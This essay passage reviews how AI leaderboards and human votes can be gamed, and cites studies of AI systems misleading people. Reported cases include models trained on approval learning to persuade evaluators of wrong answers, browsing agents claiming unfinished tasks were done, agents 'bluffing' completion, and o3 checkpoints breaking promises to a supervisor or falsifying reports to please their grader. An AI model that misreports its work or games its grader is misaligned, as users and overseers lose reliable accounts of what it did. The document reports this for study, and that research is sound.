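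In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejects the charge of favouritism. It says that any provider may submit as many versions as the site has room for, that it published its policy in March 2024, and that larger companies submit more models because they develop more.

#### Lucky scores

Identical models get different scores because different voters rate them on different prompts. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a provider allowed to publish only the higher score benefits from that noise.

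The margins of error were roughly ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two identical models would score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 would score about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing, but they report the result inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions. The operators' own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each. An advantage from luck also fades as new people vote on the released model.

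#### Versions that voters like

A provider can select for real differences between versions of a model as well as for luck. Two different versions of another Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena considers it useful for a site to help providers find their best version. But if a version leads because voters like its style, more votes will confirm its lead instead of removing it, so the reply about luck doesn't resolve this problem.

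Meta's Llama 4 Maverick may be an example. It reached second place on LMArena in April 2025, which confused users who didn't find it that good. The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* cites a TechCrunch report that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one available to users. In its first public reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes scores only for models that providers release. Willison objected that this didn't address cherry-picking, which gives companies a strong incentive to game the site.

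#### Who gets the data

Providers can also learn from the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. By these estimates, the 124 open models received 38.6% in total, which is close to LMArena's figure of 40.9% and about as much as OpenAI and Google received together.

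To see whether such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

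The training more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard without improving the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge. LMArena points out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on human votes. But it does show that training can greatly raise a model's score on one kind of prompt, with one kind of judge, without adding to the model's knowledge.

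LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. If a provider tests more than 10 versions in parallel, the site will also label the released model's score provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

### Approval and correctness

Critics often say that voters reward length and formatting. Surge AI claims that Arena visitors skim for a couple of seconds and that longer replies with bold headings and bullet points rise in the rankings. The company gives no measurements, and it sells human-labelled data, so it has an interest in discrediting free votes. A fair test would show voters the same content in different lengths and formats.

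*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) provides better evidence that presentation affects approval. Wen and colleagues trained language models to answer questions and write programs, then asked people to evaluate the results. The researchers knew which answers were correct, unlike a company that has only thumbs-up ratings.

When Wen and colleagues trained models on an imperfect reward standing in for human approval, the models learned to persuade evaluators even when the models' output was wrong. In a further experiment, the researchers used a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the perfect reward did not encourage good explanations, so the explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators tended to answer "unsure".

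Approval and correctness can therefore diverge in either direction. A company that chose between such models by approval alone could reject the more accurate one. The experiment used 2024 models and tasks with known answers, so it can't establish how often this happens with current products. But it isolates the training reward as a cause, which the GPT-4o episode does not.

### Can voters tell whether an agent finished?

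Voters can see all of a chat reply, but when an agent edits files or fills in web forms, the results are outside the chat. Voters who see only the agent's final message have to trust its own report, so they may favor an agent that only appears to have done the task, like the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

The best study of users' votes between agents is *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026). Users chose an operating system, set up a virtual desktop with their own files or websites, and wrote a task, such as sending a CV to a chat channel. Two anonymous agents attempted the task on identical machines. Users then watched recordings of both attempts, picked the better agent, and marked separately whether each had done the task correctly. After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes from 1,058 users, covering 12 agents.

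These voters could check much of what the agent did, because they had written the task themselves and the recordings showed what happened on screen, not just what the agent reported. They would still miss an error that never appeared on screen. When three new annotators labelled each of 100 recordings, their agreement was 0.78 for correctness and 0.72 for preference, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

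Ranking the agents by votes gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Some of this agreement arises because the same user gave both judgements, and a good impression could influence each. Wang and colleagues also found that users favoured agents that corrected their own mistakes or asked useful questions over others that completed about as much of the task. The best agent was correct only 52% of the time, so users must often have chosen between two failures, which the votes alone don't show.

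#### A popular agent that couldn't see the page

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study of agents that browse the web. Voters saw each agent's written record and an animation of its steps. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, although it was the only one of the five models that couldn't process images. The ranking is very uncertain because only 109 votes were spread over ten possible pairs.

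In a separate test, the researchers gave the agents 80 tasks on the BBC's website, where a privacy banner covers part of the page. R1 never detected the banner but marked 43 of the tasks as completed, more than any other model. Anupam and colleagues conclude that R1 misleads users about closing banners. Some of the 43 reports may have been true, because R1 received a list of the page's elements as text and could have found answers despite the banner. R1's votes came from other tasks, so this test doesn't show that it won them through false reports.

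New annotators took an average of 57 seconds to judge a pair of attempts. Their majority choice matched the original vote in 63% of cases, and in all cases when ties were excluded. People therefore seem to agree more on which attempt was better than on whether to call a tie.

#### Replacing or supplementing the vote

In 2026, Arena, as LMArena is now called, launched a leaderboard for agents that doesn't use side-by-side votes. The site randomly assigns a model to each session and measures what happens. If users approved 70% of one model's tasks and the average across models was 62%, that model's effect would be +8 percentage points. The first version combined five signals:

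- whether the user's last click on a task was approve or disapprove
- whether the user's messages contained more praise or complaints
- whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

The first three signals, unlike the last two, depend on the user's opinion, so they share the weakness of ordinary votes. Arena reports that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete. It calls this bluffing and describes it as rarer than openly leaving something out but more consequential. A user who doesn't notice may click approve, and the leaderboard would count a success. Arena updated its signals and definitions on 18 November 2026.

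Other designs give the judge more evidence. In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) propose a site where voters see recordings and final results and can declare both attempts unacceptable. Software would then turn failed attempts into new training tasks. Kovuru and Jannu report no results from real use. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), an agent tries out a finished product, and then a reward model trained on 20,160 human preference pairs judges it. This brought the verdicts closer to human preferences, especially when the agent could respond to what happened on screen, but agreement with people does not measure correctness.

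### Does the model aim at approval?

A model that flatters users may have learned to agree with people, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and produce that. Both tendencies lead to the same replies as long as the grader rewards flattery, so neither the GPT-4o episode nor Wen and colleagues' finding that models became more persuasive can distinguish them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores the model's output. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on such beliefs.

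The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task whatever the consequences, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how a model behaves, so the copies have no example to imitate. The two parties must want opposite things because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might infer that its developers wanted the same thing and follow the grader for their sake.

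Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
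|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly followed the grader in both conditions. Even when it was honest in the second condition, it went against what the documents said the leadership wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

The researchers also compared four stages of the run on harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't just become more responsive to everything in the documents.

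To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party. The test usually identified that party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version whose training by Redwood Research had led to reward hacking. On one style choice, it favoured the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

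This is direct evidence that a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards can drive its behaviour, and that this influence grew during a real training run. The evidence comes from only one run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

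The results are also not direct evidence about thumbs-up ratings, because the o3 run was aimed at capabilities, not at pleasing users. The same method could test a model trained on such ratings. One copy would learn that raters reward flattery while the developers want frankness, and the other would learn the reverse. If both copies flattered users equally, the ratings would have taught the model a habit of flattery. If the copy that learned that raters reward flattery flattered users more, the model would be aiming at the raters' approval.

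Better feedback should be able to correct a habit of flattery, but a model that aims at approval might respond to the same feedback by learning what graders now check for. Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to behave less reliably where it believes nobody is grading.
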